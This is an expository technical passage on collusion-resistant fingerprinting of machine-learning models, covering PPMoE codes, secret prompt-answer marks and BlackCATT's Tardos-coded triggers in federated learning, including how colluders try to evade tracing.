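The eight-position code with four symbols has 65,536 possible codewords, enough to give each of 10,000 recipients a different one, but it could not reliably identify even two colluders among them. The figure of 100 colluders among 100 recipients does not show that the code can trace colluders, because any accusation would be correct when every recipient has colluded.

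By default, PPMoE traces five colluders among 10,000 recipients with 16 positions, although the Tardos theory requires about 150 for the same number of symbols. PPMoE needs fewer because the averaged weights show how many colluders have each symbol at each position. With c colluders and q symbols, each position has C(c + q − 1, q − 1) possible sets of counts, which is 56 for five colluders and four symbols. There are about 8 × 10^17 possible groups of five among 10,000 recipients, so the owner needs at least 11 positions to give each group a different result. PPMoE's 16 positions exceed this minimum but do not provide the Tardos guarantee against strategies other than averaging.

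The tests covered only white-box access and plain averages. They do not show whether the owner could trace colluders who take a weighted average of their copies, combine layers from different copies, or offer the averaged model only through a service that returns text.

The number of experts also limits the length of the code. OLMoE has 64 experts per layer, and the owner excludes the 16 most popular. The other 48 provide three positions with 16 symbols each, so the four marked layers hold 12 positions. The strongest code in the table uses all 12 positions.

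The owner must also keep the unmarked model secret, because a recipient who obtained it could compare it with a marked copy or use it instead. The scheme is therefore unsuitable for models whose original weights are public, including those used in the tests.

### A codeword made of presence-only marks

An owner can also build a codeword from zero-bit marks. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues train a language model to give particular answers to secret prompts. Each prompt and its answer serve as one mark, and testing the prompt shows only whether that mark is present. But if each recipient's copy has a different selection of marks, the owner can identify the recipient by checking which marks are present.

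Giving each recipient entirely separate marks would not withstand collusion. The colluders could run their models side by side and, whenever one answers differently from the rest, hide the mark by refusing to answer or by giving the majority's answer.

Nasery and colleagues assign each of M marks to each recipient with probability p, so some marks appear in several copies. To trace a leaked model, the owner tests it for all M marks. Each recipient gets one point for every detected mark that was assigned to them, and the owner accuses the recipient with the highest score.

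The main example has 2,048 recipients and M = 2,048 marks, with p = 0.243, so each copy contains about 498 marks. A recipient who leaks a copy alone scores about 498 points. An innocent recipient scores about 121, because their copy contains about a quarter of the marks in the leaked copy.

Three colluders would have about 2,048 × 0.243³ ≈ 29 marks in common. If they show only those, each colluder scores 29 and the average innocent recipient scores seven. The colluders can sometimes do better by revealing extra marks. Each extra mark that only one of them has raises that colluder's score, but it also raises the scores of many innocent recipients. By revealing about the same number of these marks from each colluder, they can make it more likely that an innocent recipient has the highest score.

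The researchers considered this strategy along with majority voting, minority voting and refusing to answer whenever the models disagree. With more than 2,048 marks in total, the owner identified at least one of three colluders almost every time.

The method assumes that the colluders give the common answer whenever all their models agree. It guarantees the identification of only one colluder, and the guarantee becomes very expensive for larger coalitions. For K colluders, the number of marks in the proof grows in proportion to

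2^K × K^(K+1) × log(N/δ),

where N is the number of recipients and δ is the probability of failure. Going from three colluders to five multiplies this by about 770, whereas the length of a Tardos code would grow by a factor of 2.8. One reason is that the proof relies on marks shared by every colluder, which quickly become rare. The scoring also ignores absent marks, while a Tardos score uses both symbols. The same marks could presumably carry a Tardos code, but the paper does not test that.

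Nasery and colleagues argue that large coalitions are unlikely, since running K models for every query takes K times as much computation. This argument is reasonable for colluders who compare their models' answers, but not for those who average their models' weights, because the average is a single model that takes no more computation to run than one copy.

The approach requires a model that can hold many marks. Earlier methods trained the model to give unrelated random answers to ordinary English prompts, and the model's performance fell noticeably after 256 marks. Nasery and colleagues choose answers that are unusual but plausible. They rank the possible next tokens by probability, skip the most likely ones that together make up 80% of the probability, and pick one of the next three at random. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B held 24,576 marks without a significant loss of performance.

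Fine-tuning also removes many marks. When the model started with 8,192 marks, a little over 60% survived training on a standard set of instructions. The researchers leave the combination of fine-tuning and collusion to future work, but it could be a serious problem, because three colluders may have only about 29 marks in common even before fine-tuning.

This code uses its payload inefficiently. The presence or absence of each mark carries 0.8 bits, so 2,048 marks carry about 1,640 bits, while numbering 2,048 recipients takes only 11 bits. The owner also has to test every mark, whereas a PPMoE copy requires 128 text queries. However, the method needs only black-box access and works with an ordinary language model. The owner can release copies one at a time, because each new selection is independent of the earlier ones.

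### Tracing through queries in federated learning

In federated learning, several participants train a shared model without handing over their data. Each one trains a copy locally, and a central aggregator combines the changes and sends out updated copies. Every participant therefore has a working model during training and could leak it. One participant could also register twice to get two different copies.

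*BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026) traces such leaks in image classifiers. The aggregator uses the same 250 trigger images for every participant but trains the copies to give different labels from one another. The labels are the symbols of a Tardos code, so the code for a network with 100 classes has 100 symbols. The aggregator queries a suspect model with the trigger images and calculates the scores from the labels it returns.

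Tardos codes alone are not enough to trace colluders, because averaging their networks can violate the marking assumption. If one copy labels a trigger "cat" and another labels it "truck", the averaged network may label it "ship". Neither colluder's copy gives that label, so it is not evidence against them and may implicate someone else. With ordinary trigger training, the aggregator could trace a single leaker but usually missed coalitions.

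BlackCATT trains for collusion in advance. While marking one participant's copy, the aggregator averages it with each of five others and adds a loss term for each average:

min(loss on the first participant's label, loss on the second participant's label).

This term is low when the averaged network gives either of the two labels, as the marking assumption requires. The aggregator also adjusts the trigger images so that even small differences between copies produce different labels. A third measure keeps the copies' outputs similar on unrelated images, because otherwise the copies can become so different that the participants' updates no longer combine usefully.

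The researchers tested 20 participants over 1,500 rounds of training, averaging random groups of two or five copies. The table shows how often the aggregator, using the final set of triggers, failed to identify any colluder.

| Network and data | Round of the leak | Accuracy | Missed, two colluders | Missed, five colluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.5% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 87.5% | 20% | 94% |
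| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 1,500 | 87.6% | 0% | 54% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 250 | 68.9% | 72% | 100% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 500 | 69.4% | 0% | 39% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 1,500 | 70.2% | 0% | 0% |

Early leaks are the main weakness. A network from round 250 is only about one percentage point less accurate than the final one, but its mark is much harder to trace, partly because the aggregator keeps changing the triggers. With the triggers saved from round 250, the aggregator missed 8% of two-member coalitions for ResNet18 instead of 72%, and 63% for VGG16 instead of 100%. The aggregator should therefore keep old sets of triggers, though trying several sets on a suspect model raises the chance of a false accusation.

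In most cases, tracing worked as well when colluders took whole layers from different copies as when they averaged the copies, even though training had simulated only averaging.

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues set the false-accusation limit at one in a million and saw no false accusations. To measure the rate, they raised the limit to 10%. False accusations then occurred in at most 4.2% of the tests on leaked models and in 8.4% of the tests on 250 unmarked networks. The formula held at 10%, but that result can't confirm a rate of one in a million. The formula assumes that the triggers are independent of the labels, and BlackCATT weakens that assumption by adjusting the triggers.

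The scheme also requires everyone to trust the aggregator. It has every participant's copy, so it could leak one and the labels would wrongly identify that participant as the source.
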